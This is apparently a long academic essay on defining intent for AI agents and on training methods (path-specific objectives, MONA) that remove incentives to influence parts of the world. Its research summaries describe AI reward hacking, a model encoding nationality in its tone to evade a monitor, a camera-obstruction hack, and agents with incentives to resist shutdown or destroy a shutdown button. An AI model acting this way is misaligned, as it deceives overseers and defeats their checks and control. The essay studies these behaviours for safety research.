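The reference to the agent's own model matters in a story philosophers have discussed since the 1960s. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he thought the pedestrian was someone else, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running him over. Similarly, an AI agent whose model of the world doesn't connect its waste pipe to the town's water supply can't intend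 to poison the town through that pipe.

The definition covers means as well as ends. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that, to fetch coffee, must get beans, operate an espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished. If any of these steps were going to happen without its help, the robot could skip that step. It therefore intends all of them, including resisting being switched off, although nobody gave it that goal. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows in the graph leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility, so the graph can sometimes rule out an intention without any calculation.

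*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts this test to distinguish deceiving people from misleading them by accident. But it applies the test to a system's design, counting an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's architecture. This can reveal the designers' aims, but not any aims the system learned in training.

We can do these calculations only if we know the agent's utilities and beliefs and assume that it chooses whatever scores highest. Trained networks have no list of goals to read, so Ward and colleagues also propose a version of the test that uses only behaviour.

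### What lawyers need from a definition

Criminal law has long experience of deciding what people intended. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, drew on it to list twelve requirements that a definition for algorithms should meet:

1. An agent can intend only results that it is aware of, or could be.
2. It must have been free to choose a different action.
3. It must have acted, and not merely wished or planned.
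4. Its action must be a cause of the result.
5. It must have foreseen that the action could have this result.
6. The result need not have been likely.
7. An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means.
8. Side effects can count as obliquely intended if they were extremely likely.
9. An agent intends to bring about a future result only if it is committed to acting for it.
10. The agent's own beliefs about causes and probabilities are the ones that matter.
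11. It must have had the intention at the time it acted.
12. The intention does not depend on success.

Some of these come from cases where a simpler rule would let people escape blame. An assassin may fire from so far away that he expects to miss. Ashton argues that if he hits, he still intended to kill, since otherwise people could try long shots with impunity. In an English case from 1960, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was his means of exposing corruption. Since 1981, British law has allowed courts to convict people of attempting the impossible. Someone who plants a fake bomb, believing it is real, intends an explosion even though the bomb could not have exploded.

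Ward and colleagues compare their definition with seven of Ashton's requirements and conclude that it meets all of them except the one about side effects. The definition handles the assassin well, since under it he intends a death in the settings where the bullet hits, however rare they are, even if he misses.

Ashton's definition of direct intent, the most serious kind, is much broader. An agent directly intends a foreseeable result if it aims at that result or if it could have done something less likely to cause it. Ashton defends the second condition on the grounds that it reflects what courts do when they can't know what a defendant was thinking. But an agent that could have idled would then directly intend its electricity bill and the warm air outside the building, and almost nothing would count as a side effect. It seems better to ask, as Ward and colleagues do, whether the agent would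 have lost its reason to act if the result had been guaranteed than whether it could have avoided the result.

### Harm that the agent merely foresees

The narrower test has a drawback. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies both earlier definitions to a man who can either put a bomb on his own plane for the insurance or go shopping. The payout is worth 100 to him and shopping is worth 1. Let $c$ be the disutility to him, from guilt or regret, of the deaths of the passengers and crew.

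Planting the bomb scores $100 - c$. If everyone on board were going to die anyway, going shopping would score $1 - c$. The deaths subtract $c$ from both scores, so the bomb is better by 99 whatever $c$ is, and he therefore didn't intend the deaths. If we instead guarantee the payout without anyone having to die, going shopping scores 101, more than planting the bomb, so he did intend to collect the insurance.

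The value of $c$ still affects what he does, because he would go shopping if it were more than 99. By this test, he does not intend to kill the people on the plane, but only because he cares too little about them to leave them alone.

Ashton doesn't regard this as a mistake, since the man wasn't aiming at the deaths. English law can still convict him of murder through oblique intent, a separate category for side effects that are virtually certain. Ashton does criticise the 2018 definition for requiring a utility for every combination of events, even impossible ones. To apply it, for example, we have to decide how much the man would value an insurance payout for a plane that hadn't exploded.

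An agent that gives no weight to a harm presents the same problem. The fish in the river don't appear in the data centre's calculations, so guaranteeing their deaths makes no difference to how it values any of its options. The result would be the same if the fish were people in a town downstream, even if the agent knew exactly how many of them would die.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with such harm by defining a degree of blameworthiness, separate from intention. It starts from how much more likely the agent made the harm than some alternative would have. If using the river is certain to kill the fish, and a cooling pond would certainly spare them but cost 2 more, the difference in probability is 1. They multiply this difference by $(N - 2)/N$ to allow for the extra cost, where $N$ is larger than the cost of any available action and depends on how much we think cost excuses harm. If $N$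 is 10, the agent's degree of blameworthiness for the dead fish is 0.8, whether or not it intended to kill them.

They also let us calculate blame using the probabilities the agent should have had, instead of the ones it did have. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings about patients with heart conditions. The doctor believes the drug is safe, but is still to blame when a patient with a heart condition dies. An agent that avoided testing its waste for poison would also be to blame, though it could truthfully report that it never intended to hurt anyone.

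## Training an agent that has no reason to influence part of the world

The agent in the hurricane example directs storms at factories because the strikes raise its score. Its designers can't forbid it to affect the weather, since even its cooling fans do that. But they could train it on a score that ignores any benefit it gets through the weather. The fans would still affect where storms go, but the agent would gain nothing by steering them.

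### When influence pays

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it can influence that variable and doing so changes its utility. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, give the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He has this incentive on the grass. He would also like to control the weather, but he has no such incentive on it because his sprinkler can't change it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, make the same point about a chess program, which would gain if its opponent resigned at once but may have no way to bring that about.

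To test for the incentive, we can imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable we are interested in, and the other copy has all the remaining effects. If changing the first copy would change the agent's utility, the agent has the incentive. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, let $\pi^*$ be a policy that gives the highest expected utility, and let $X_d$ be the value that variable $X$ would take if the agent made decision $d$. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every such policy, some decision $d$ gives

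$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U].$$

Suppose a recommender system does best by showing polarising posts, which get eight clicks a day. The same posts would get only six clicks from a user whose opinions had developed under ordinary posts. Changing only the user's opinions changes the number of clicks, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

Designers can often rule out the incentive without knowing any probabilities or utilities. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal influence diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to the variable and on to the utility. Even with such a path, the incentive may be absent, depending on the probabilities and utilities, and the diagram doesn't show how strong it would be.

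Everitt and colleagues change the recommender's reward so that it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. A separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts how many clicks each post will get, and the recommender is rewarded for the predicted clicks rather than the actual ones. It still has a reason to choose interesting posts. However, the model has to predict the clicks of the user as they were before the recommender influenced them. If it were trained on people who had already read a long series of the recommender's posts, its predictions would include the effects of their changed opinions. One solution is to train it to predict the clicks each post would get if the recommender offered that post on its own.

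An impact measure adds arrows to the diagram. A penalty for changing the weather, for example, adds an arrow from the weather to the agent's utility, which gives the agent an incentive to control the weather. This is why Arbital's agent builds a weather-control system. If the designers cut the path instead, the agent has no reason to change the weather or to protect it from change.

This requirement is stricter than the test for intention. In one version of the hurricane example, the fans sent storms at the factories without the agent directing them, and the strikes counted as a side effect because they added only 0.5 to the utility. But normal cooling scores 9.5 with the strikes and 9 without them, so the agent still has an instrumental control incentive on the weather. An intention also requires a path through the variable to the utility, so cutting that path removes both the incentive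 and the intention.

Neither concept covers effects that are useless to the agent, such as the death of the fish in the river. A 2025 revision of the paper by Carey and colleagues covers them by adding the impact incentive, which applies to variables that an agent will affect whether it intends to or not.

### Delicate parts of the world

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this analysis into a general training method. They designed it for *delicate state*, their term for a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A user's political beliefs are an example, because we wouldn't want a company to specify which beliefs its recommender should encourage, and a system that set out to change people's beliefs could do a lot of damage.

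They give several reasons why a reward can be hard to write:

- There may be no defensible ranking of the possible outcomes, as with political beliefs.
- There may be a ranking that we don't trust the designers to describe.
- The agent may be able to alter the program that calculates its reward, and the altered program might not punish it for doing so.
- The law may forbid the reward. A trading agent that deliberately moves the price of a share may be manipulating the market.
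- People may want to keep roles separate, as when they ask judges to apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

The designers have to leave the delicate state out of the reward and also remove any indirect benefit from influencing it, such as the extra clicks that the recommender got by changing opinions.

An agent with no reason to influence the delicate state will still affect it by accident. The method therefore also depends on the state being stable, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it.

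### Scoring an action as if it had not affected the delicate state

A *path-specific objective* counts only the benefits that reach the agent along permitted causal paths. The designers calculate it as follows:

1. They draw a diagram of the agent's situation and divide the world into the delicate state, $Z$, and everything else.
2. They choose a default action, $\bar a$, such as doing nothing. They also assume a policy for the agent's later actions, so that they can consider one decision at a time.
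3. They estimate $Z_{\bar a}$, the values that the delicate state would take if the agent chose the default action.
4. For each action $a$ that the agent could take, they work out its effects on the rest of the world while holding the delicate state at $Z_{\bar a}$. Filling in a value like this is called *imputing* it.
5. They train the agent to choose the action with the highest resulting score.

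An ordinary agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[U_{a,\,Z_a}]$, where the delicate state responds to its action. The new agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}].$$

Strictly, the path-specific objective is this score minus the default action's score, but subtracting the same amount from every option doesn't change which one is best.

In the diagram, the designers have removed every arrow that leads into the delicate state from the agent's actions or from the rest of the world. If they removed only the arrows from the agent's actions, the agent could still move the storms by heating the sea. They keep the arrows that lead out of the delicate state, so the agent can still take the weather into account when it decides how hard to run its fans.

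There are three ways to estimate what the delicate state would have been:

- A *policy baseline* simulates the delicate state under a policy that the designers trust. For the weather, they could run a forecast in which the agent stays idle. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- A *state baseline* uses a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, such as the normal pattern of the seasons.
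- A *fixed state* assumes that the delicate state stays as it is. This is reasonable for something that changes slowly, but it would be a poor forecast of next week's weather.

Whichever they choose, the estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action they are scoring. If they used the weather the action would really produce, they would be doing ordinary training.

### The person on the path

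Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the method with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long route, the ice cream melts and the agent gets a reward of 1. The short route would give a reward of 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward itself but clears the short route.

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and scores 10. To calculate a path-specific objective, the designers treat the person's position as delicate and fix it at "on the path", whatever the agent does. Pushing the person no longer helps, because the short way still counts as blocked in the calculation. The agent therefore takes the long way, which scores 1.

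The path-specific agent gives up 9 points, as the designers wanted, because the reward left out the person's interests. In such a simple example, they could instead have deducted 11 points for barging. The ordinary agent's behaviour would then score 10 − 11 = −1, while the path-specific agent's would score 1. But the path-specific agent behaves well without anyone having to decide how many points to deduct for a person ending up in the river.

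Farquhar, Carey and Everitt then give the agent a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. After such an accident, it starts its next calculation with the person in the river and takes the short way. It earns 1.43 on average, or 0.9 after the deduction for barging. An agent that still took the long way after an accident would do worse by both measures.

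They think this is often what we would want, because the agent adapts to changes in the delicate state without trying to cause them. But nothing in its objective would lead it to help the person out of the water. The doctrine of double effect is stricter, because it requires people to reduce the harm they foresee.

### The hurricanes again

In the hurricane example, directed cooling beat normal cooling by 12 to 9 because the strikes on the factories added 4. Suppose the designers treat the weather as delicate and choose idling as the default. If no storms would strike the factories while the agent was idle, the designers impute weather without strikes. Directed cooling then scores 10 − 1 − 1 = 8 and normal cooling still scores 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent cools the building normally.

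If storms were already heading for the factories, the imputed weather would include them, and both methods would gain the same 4 points. The agent would still have no reason to spend anything on directing storms, because it treats them as beyond its control. The number of storms that the fans cause or prevent doesn't enter the calculation, so butterfly effects can't dominate the score as they dominated the count of changed variables.

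The method also deals with an agent that exploits a side effect without doing anything extra to cause it. For example, an agent might run its fans because their hot air will close a neighbouring factory and so keep the local grid from overloading. Kamm's doctrine of triple effect might excuse this. If the designers treat the factory as delicate, the agent has to plan as if the factory will stay open. Running the fans would then overload the grid in the agent's plan, so the closure can't be part of the agent's reason for running them.

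But a path-specific objective can also remove a good reason to avoid a side effect. The agent with the silent pump chose it only because noise in the street lowered its score. If the designers treat noise as delicate and compute the score as if the street were as quiet as it would be had the agent idled, the agent switches to the loud pump, which now scores higher. Designers therefore shouldn't treat everything people care about as delicate. If they can give an effect a sensible weight, as they probably can for noise, they should leave it in the score.

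Designers must choose what to treat as delicate, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call "a complicated ethical decision". They must also know which variables affect which, and be able to observe the delicate state at least partly. Observing it is difficult if it consists of people's beliefs.

### Why experiments can't supply the answer

Experiments usually can't measure these scores when the effects unfold over several steps. Suppose today's posts affect how often a user visits the site tomorrow. More visits bring more clicks, which the designers want to count as a benefit. But more visits also change the user's opinions, which brings more clicks too. To score today's posts, we need to know how much a user would click if they visited as often as these posts would lead them to, but held the opinions they would have formed by visiting as often as the default posts would lead them to.

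No real user is in that position, so we could show the chosen posts to a thousand people and the default posts to another thousand and still not observe the combination we need. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that experiments can't determine such an effect if a permitted path and a blocked path run through the same intermediate variable, here the number of visits, and separate after it.

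A programmer can simulate the same user twice with the same random numbers, record the user's opinions in the default run and insert them into the other run. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt calculated scores this way for a simulated recommender. They found that the method slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and that it added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Outside a simulation, designers need further assumptions about how the two versions of events are related.

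An inaccurate estimate doesn't give the agent a reason to influence that part of the world. Suppose a forecast wrongly predicts that storms will strike the factories. The agent may plan badly, but it still can't gain by directing storms, because its actions don't change the forecast.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, had already formalised a similar proposal, which she credits to Chris Olah. The AI maximises a quantity while ignoring any effect its action has through a chosen channel. For instance, it might try to get a high reward while ignoring the possibility of rewriting the program that calculates the reward.

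Her version has no default action. It imputes the channel's value from the AI's own policy, and accepts the policy only if no alternative would score higher with the channel behaving as it does under that policy. This can have odd results. In her example, the channel is a shutdown button, and the AI has four options:

| Action | What happens to the button | Score if pressed | Score if not pressed |
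|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | Nobody presses it | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | The AI presses it | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | People press it | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Nobody can press it | 0 | 9 |

If the AI plans to shut down, nobody will press the button, so it would do better to make paperclips. If it plans to make 10 paperclips, people will press the button, so it would do better to shut down. No single action satisfies the rule, so the AI has to shut down half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half. Each of those actions then has an expected score of 5 in its calculations, compared with 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it.

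The AI leaves the button alone, as Taylor wanted. But its real score is always 0, because nobody presses the button when it shuts down and people always press it when it makes paperclips. Using a fixed default action avoids this circularity. If the default is to shut down immediately, the imputed button is unpressed, and the AI makes 10 paperclips. It doesn't interfere with the button, and people can then press it.

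*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor, suggests another way to make the channel independent of the AI's action. This method also requires an assumption about which actions the AI might have taken, so some default is hard to avoid.

A commenter on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* found that an AI following Taylor's rule can also ignore useful evidence. Suppose a coin toss determines whether someone will press the button, and the AI sees the coin before it acts. We might want it to make paperclips if the coin means the button will be pressed, and staples otherwise. But Taylor's rule draws the imputed button from a separate imaginary run with its own coin toss, so the AI ignores the coin it saw. A path-specific objective can avoid this by keeping the same coin toss when it imputes the button.

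Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that several other proposals fit their scheme, many of them concerning agents that might tamper with their own rewards. With counterfactual rewards, designers score the agent using the reward function that would have existed if the agent had followed a default policy, so the agent gains nothing by changing the real one. With decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, a person gives feedback on one action while the agent carries out another, both chosen by the same policy. An action that corrupts the feedback therefore doesn't improve its own rating.

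Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tried moving a group of learning systems between copies of an environment, so that each system would inherit changes that another had made. This weakened the incentive to influence the environment but didn't remove it, because each system eventually returned to a copy it had already influenced.

### Removing the incentive to plan ahead

The more recent *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to an agent's own future. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want. It can take several steps, and an early step may look harmless until a later one exploits it. *MONA* removes the agent's incentive to set up such a hack.

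In ordinary reinforcement learning, a training method that makes rewarded actions more likely, an agent learns to choose each action for its immediate reward plus the rewards it expects later. A MONA agent instead maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the current situation, $a_i$ is the action, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

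Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has instrumental control incentives on all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has them only on the state and reward of the current step. They point out that the recommender that maximises predicted clicks is a special case of MONA in which the system receives only approval, with no reward from the real environment.

The method was tested on language models in two settings. In the first, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It got credit for writing valid and correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer. For example, tests for recognising prime numbers might include only primes, so a program that always answered "yes" would pass. The model's reward was high, but its programs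 did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower reward during training but wrote better programs, because its test-writing step earned nothing from making the later step easier.

In the second setting, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide, from that version alone, whether to grant the loan. The researchers made up the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, and approved or rejected the loan accordingly. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell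 sharply, while the MONA model's performance barely changed.

The method fails if the approval depends on what happens next. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from the rewritten application, and used the result as the approval. The model being trained again learned to convey nationality through its tone, and the frozen copy responded to that tone. Path-specific objectives have the same weakness if the imputed value depends on the agent's action.

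Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a related problem in actor-critic systems, where an "actor" chooses actions to get high scores from a "critic" that predicts the actions' rewards. A diagram of the actor's single decision may show no incentive to control later events, but the actor behaves as if it had one because the critic's scores already reflect those events.

MONA can also prevent an agent from finding good strategies that people don't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo won a game against the champion Lee Sedol after playing a move that experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved that move in advance. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to the tests. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, but thought it might be needed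 for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

Good approval may also be difficult to produce automatically. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeats an experiment from the original paper in which an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees the block go in, but the agent can obstruct the camera with one block and then get credit for pushing in both. The study confirms that the agent hacks 91.5 per cent of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA with perfect approval. In small pilot runs, the best version that learned its approval model from data also avoided hacking, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent with perfect approval. Because the agent so rarely did the task, this isn't strong evidence that learned approval works, although longer training might help.

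*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists other problems to which researchers have applied causal models of incentives, including reward tampering, discrimination, political polarisation, deception and manipulation. But *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) notes that incentive analysis is descriptive, and that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decisions.

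Conversely, an agent may pursue something its training gave it no incentive to pursue. Path-specific objectives and MONA change the score an agent learns from, but they don't guarantee what it will learn. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it might carry out multi-step tricks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

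## Does the answer depend on how the world is described?

A path-specific objective is defined on a causal diagram, and two people can diagram the same situation with different variables. If an agent's intentions depend on which diagram is used, a rule against intending harm may be easy to evade, because a capable planner could describe its plan so that the harm counted as a side effect. Philosophers found this weakness in the doctrine of double effect long before anyone tried to program it. They call it the closeness problem because it concerns harms that seem too close to an agent's means to count as side effects.

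### The man in the mouth of the cave

*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) describes cavers who let a fat man lead the way out. He gets stuck in the mouth of the cave while floodwater rises behind him, and the others have a stick of dynamite. In one version his head is outside, so if they do nothing, he will survive and they will drown. Suppose they blow him up and then explain that they never intended to kill him. They only wanted to blow him into small pieces, or just to get him out of the hole, and would have been delighted if he had lived.

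Foot finds this ridiculous and thinks supporters of the doctrine would rightly reject it, but would have "considerable difficulty in explaining where the line is to be drawn". If anything very close to our aim counts as part of it, we need to know what "close" means.

The terror bomber, whom the doctrine was supposed to condemn, can make a similar excuse. Bennett pointed out that the bomber needs the children only to seem dead until the surrender, so he can say that he intended them to seem dead and merely foresaw that they would be dead.

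Bennett thought this result absurd, but he also gave an example where the same kind of distinction looks reasonable. A politician breaks up a trade union so that it can't strike at Christmas. He knows the union will never recover, but he cares only about preventing that strike. It seems fair to say that he doesn't intend the union's permanent end. Ideally, a rule that stops the bomber from separating "dead until the surrender" from "dead for good" would still let the politician separate disabling the union over Christmas from ending it permanently.

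A quick answer to the bomber is that the children's deaths are a means after all. *Terror, Targeting and Double Effect* and *Plans and their Accomplishment* both point out that he has to make the children look dead somehow, and he has chosen to do it by killing them rather than by using holograms or mind-altering drugs.

Fitzpatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, gives the same answer but sees that the bomber can fall back on a narrower description of his means. The bomber can say that he meant to hit the children hard enough to leave them looking dead, and that their deaths were a further result of the impact. The cavers can say something similar from the start, because they don't kill the man in order to blow him up.

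### Three repairs and what they cost

Fitzpatrick proposes that a harm is too close to a means when the means *constitutes* the harm instead of merely causing it. A trolley's change of track causes a death further down the line, but the two are different states of affairs. When the cavers' dynamite blows the man to bits, that constitutes his death, and no further event kills him. The cavers therefore cannot aim at the explosion of his body without aiming at his death, just as an archer cannot aim at a spot on a target without aiming at the target.

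This is more careful than saying that blowing him up and killing him are the same act. By that reasoning, turning the trolley and killing the person on the side track would also be the same act, and that death, the doctrine's standard example of a side effect, would no longer count as one.

Fitzpatrick discusses two of the repair's awkward results. In one case, a university's rules make any student with an F ineligible for financial aid. The F then constitutes the ineligibility, but a teacher who dislikes the rule and gives a deserved F doesn't seem to intend the loss of aid. Fitzpatrick could accept that the teacher does intend it, but prefers to limit the account to natural relations and exclude those that other people create by convention. This would be a large exception for software. For example, when an agent cancels a clinic's account, the cancellation may amount to shutting the staff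 out of their records only because of a contract.

The other result concerns a bomber who flattens a district to kill one militant. On Fitzpatrick's account, destroying the district constitutes destroying the people in it, so the bomber intends their deaths, although their presence is of no use to him. Fitzpatrick accepts this and still thinks terror bombing is typically worse. But the account leaves it unclear whether the tactical bomber intends the children's deaths, since his explosion destroys both the facility and the hospital. Their deaths are a side effect if we describe his means as destroying the facility, but intended if we describe it as destroying the block containing both buildings. We would need some further reason to prefer one description.

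Warren Quinn asked whether the agent deliberately involved the victims in something to gain from their involvement, and harmed them as a result, rather than whether the agent intended the harm itself. He called this direct agency and thought it harder to justify than other harmful action, which he called indirect. The terror bomber bombs the children and the cavers blow up the man because they will gain from doing so, so both are cases of direct agency whether or not they need their victims dead.

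Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that the problem of closeness arises again under Quinn's definition. In one of their cases, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he tricks Sam into driving to a coffeehouse, foreseeing that one of the drunk drivers racing nearby will kill him. Jack gains from Sam's departure and has no use for Sam's death, so he resembles the tactical bomber, but Quinn's definition makes this direct agency. Quinn could require the harm to come from the exact aspect of the victim's involvement that was useful to the agent. Jack's agency would then be indirect, because the useful aspect was Sam's absence from the library, and that didn't kill him. But the terror bomber's agency would become indirect too, because he benefited from the children seeming dead, and that isn't what harmed them.

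The example may be less damaging than they think, since Jack does use Sam and sends him to his death in the process. Another of their cases is harder to answer. Quinn had discussed David Lewis's example of a bomber who convinces the enemy's leaders with the flash of his bombs, an instant before anyone is hurt. Quinn replied that this bomber still involves the people below, because he needs the bombs to explode over them. Fischer and colleagues replace the flash with an optical illusion that the plane produces on its final approach. The bombs then drop automatically, and nobody in the city has any part in the illusion. Quinn would have to call this agency indirect, and therefore easier to justify, though the raid is just as bad.

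Quinn's version also covers some actions that people admire. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade uses his own body to protect his friends. The doctrine traditionally excused him because he merely foresees his death, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that on Quinn's view he has involved himself directly. Anyone who adopts that view needs another reason to approve of him.

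In 2015 Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless reviewed the attempts to solve the closeness problem and concluded that they all fall short. They defend replacing the distinction between intended and foreseen harm with a principle like Quinn's. Using this principle avoids the question of whether a harm is close enough to the means, but they have to account for the cases of the soldier and the optical illusion.

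Stuchlik replied to them in *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017). *The Closeness Problem* (Stuchlik 2021), a chapter defending the doctrine, grants that a criterion of closeness is extremely difficult to find. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest version of the objection may be a dilemma that combines two existing versions, and that nobody has solved it.

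### One plan and two graphs

Causal models clear up an ambiguity in Bennett's question about whether the bombers would have gone ahead without the deaths. If they stop believing that children will die but keep all their other beliefs, both go ahead, since the terror bomber still believes that the raid will frighten the enemy. If they also revise their other beliefs to fit, neither goes ahead, because the tactical bomber would infer that his bombs will miss the facility. To distinguish the two bombers, we have to remove the deaths and update their effects, but keep their causes fixed. An intervention on a causal graph does this automatically once someone has chosen the variables.

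The caver example shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose the cavers assign a value of 10 to escaping, −1 to lighting the dynamite, and −3 to the man's death, which they regret. Using the dynamite then scores 10 − 1 − 3 = 6, and waiting scores 0. They intend an effect if waiting would be at least as good as using the dynamite once that effect was guaranteed.

In one graph, a single variable stands for the blast and the death together:

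$$\text{dynamite} \to \text{blast and death} \to \text{exit clear} \to \text{escape}$$

If we guarantee this variable while the cavers wait, the exit clears and they escape without paying for the dynamite. Waiting then scores 10 − 3 = 7, which is more than 6, so the cavers intended both the blast and the death.

In the other graph, the blast and the death are separate variables:

$$\text{dynamite} \to \text{blast} \to \text{exit clear} \to \text{escape}, \qquad \text{blast} \to \text{death}$$

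Guaranteeing the blast gives the same 7 points as before, so the cavers intended the blast. But if we guarantee only the death, the man dies in the hole, the exit stays blocked, and waiting scores −3. Guaranteeing both doesn't make the death intended either, because the blast is enough by itself. So on this graph, the cavers didn't intend to kill him, yet nothing about them differs between the two graphs, including what they want and expect.

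Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same reversal in the loop case, in which a trolley stops because it hits a man on the side track. The agent intends only the hit if the model treats the hit and the death as separate variables, but intends the death if a single variable covers both. They describe intention as "very much model dependent" and suggest that the single variable is right for an agent who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

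Adding a variable can also reveal an intention. In another example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a student studies to get good grades, which will also get her a job. The grades and the job each add 10 to her utility, and studying subtracts 1. If we guarantee the grades, the job follows and she has no reason to study, so by the test she intends to get the grades but not the job. They then add a variable for the sense of accomplishment from good grades. Guaranteeing only that feeling or only the job wouldn't stop her studying, but guaranteeing both would. By the test, she now intends to get the job, as most people would have said at the start.

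The choice also affects training. Suppose designers want an agent in the cavers' position to have no reason to kill, so they treat the man's death as delicate and compute the score as if he stayed alive. In this calculation the blast still clears the exit but the death no longer lowers the score, so using the dynamite becomes more attractive, scoring 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 6. If they instead treat the position and condition of his body as delicate, the agent has to plan as if he will remain stuck. Using the dynamite then scores −1, so the agent waits.

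This second choice resembles Quinn's repair, because it protects the man from being used, whether or not his death was useful. It has a similar drawback, since the agent would get no credit for pulling him free with a rope.

### Compared with what?

The test's result also depends on which alternatives are in the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man choosing between two jobs. Both pay $1,000, which is worth 5 to him, and the work at either subtracts 1. The first job would impress his girlfriend, which is worth 3, and the second would please his parents, which is worth 2. He takes the first job, for a score of 5 + 3 − 1 = 7.

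Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, because he would stay at home only if he could have both without working. But suppose everyone expected him to take the job his parents prefer, and we compare his choice with that job instead. Both jobs would earn him the money, so by this comparison he intends only to impress her.

Both answers are sensible, since people ask "why work?" and "why that job?" as different questions. But a badly chosen list of alternatives can hide a motive. In another example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, someone can save two people and ruin a new pair of shoes, save one person and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. Each life saved adds 10 to the score, ruining the shoes subtracts 10.5, and any rescue subtracts 1, so saving one person scores 9 and saving two scores 8.5. If we compare saving one person with just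 doing nothing, the rescuer intends only to save a life. We discover the concern for the shoes only if the list also includes saving two.

Comparing the action with every alternative doesn't solve this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who can support either five schools and four clinics or two schools and five clinics, and who values a school and a clinic equally. He picks the first programme. If the alternatives include both the other programme and doing nothing, then under the test only his support for the schools counts as intended, because he would switch programmes if the schools were guaranteed anyway. They suggest choosing alternatives that someone has a reason to consider, such as doing nothing or doing what society thinks right.

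An agent that chose its own reference set could exploit this freedom. Suppose the agent that cools its building by sending storms at factories compares its plan only with costlier ways of sending the same storms. The strikes happen under every option, just as the man earns his money under either job. The test would show that the agent intended to save money, but not whether it intended the strikes. If the reference set also includes normal cooling, the test shows that the agent did intend them. The designers should therefore choose the reference set and include harmless ways of doing the task.

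### A path through everything

The closeness problem concerns variables that are almost inseparable, but butterfly effects connect variables that seem unrelated. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows an instrumental control incentive on any variable that lies on a path from the decision to the utility. They don't apply this to butterfly effects, but if those effects put nearly every variable on such a path, the graph would allow an instrumental control incentive on nearly every variable.

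Suppose the agent's score depends on a data centre's electricity costs over a year. The centre's fans eventually alter the weather over the whole planet, which affects when people travel, what they buy and how much power they use, and so the price of electricity. A complete graph would have a path from the fans to the agent's score through almost everything that happened in between, including traffic and political opinions in distant countries. The graph would allow an incentive to control all of it. Mr Jones would also have an incentive to control the weather, though he supposedly has none because his sprinkler can't change it.

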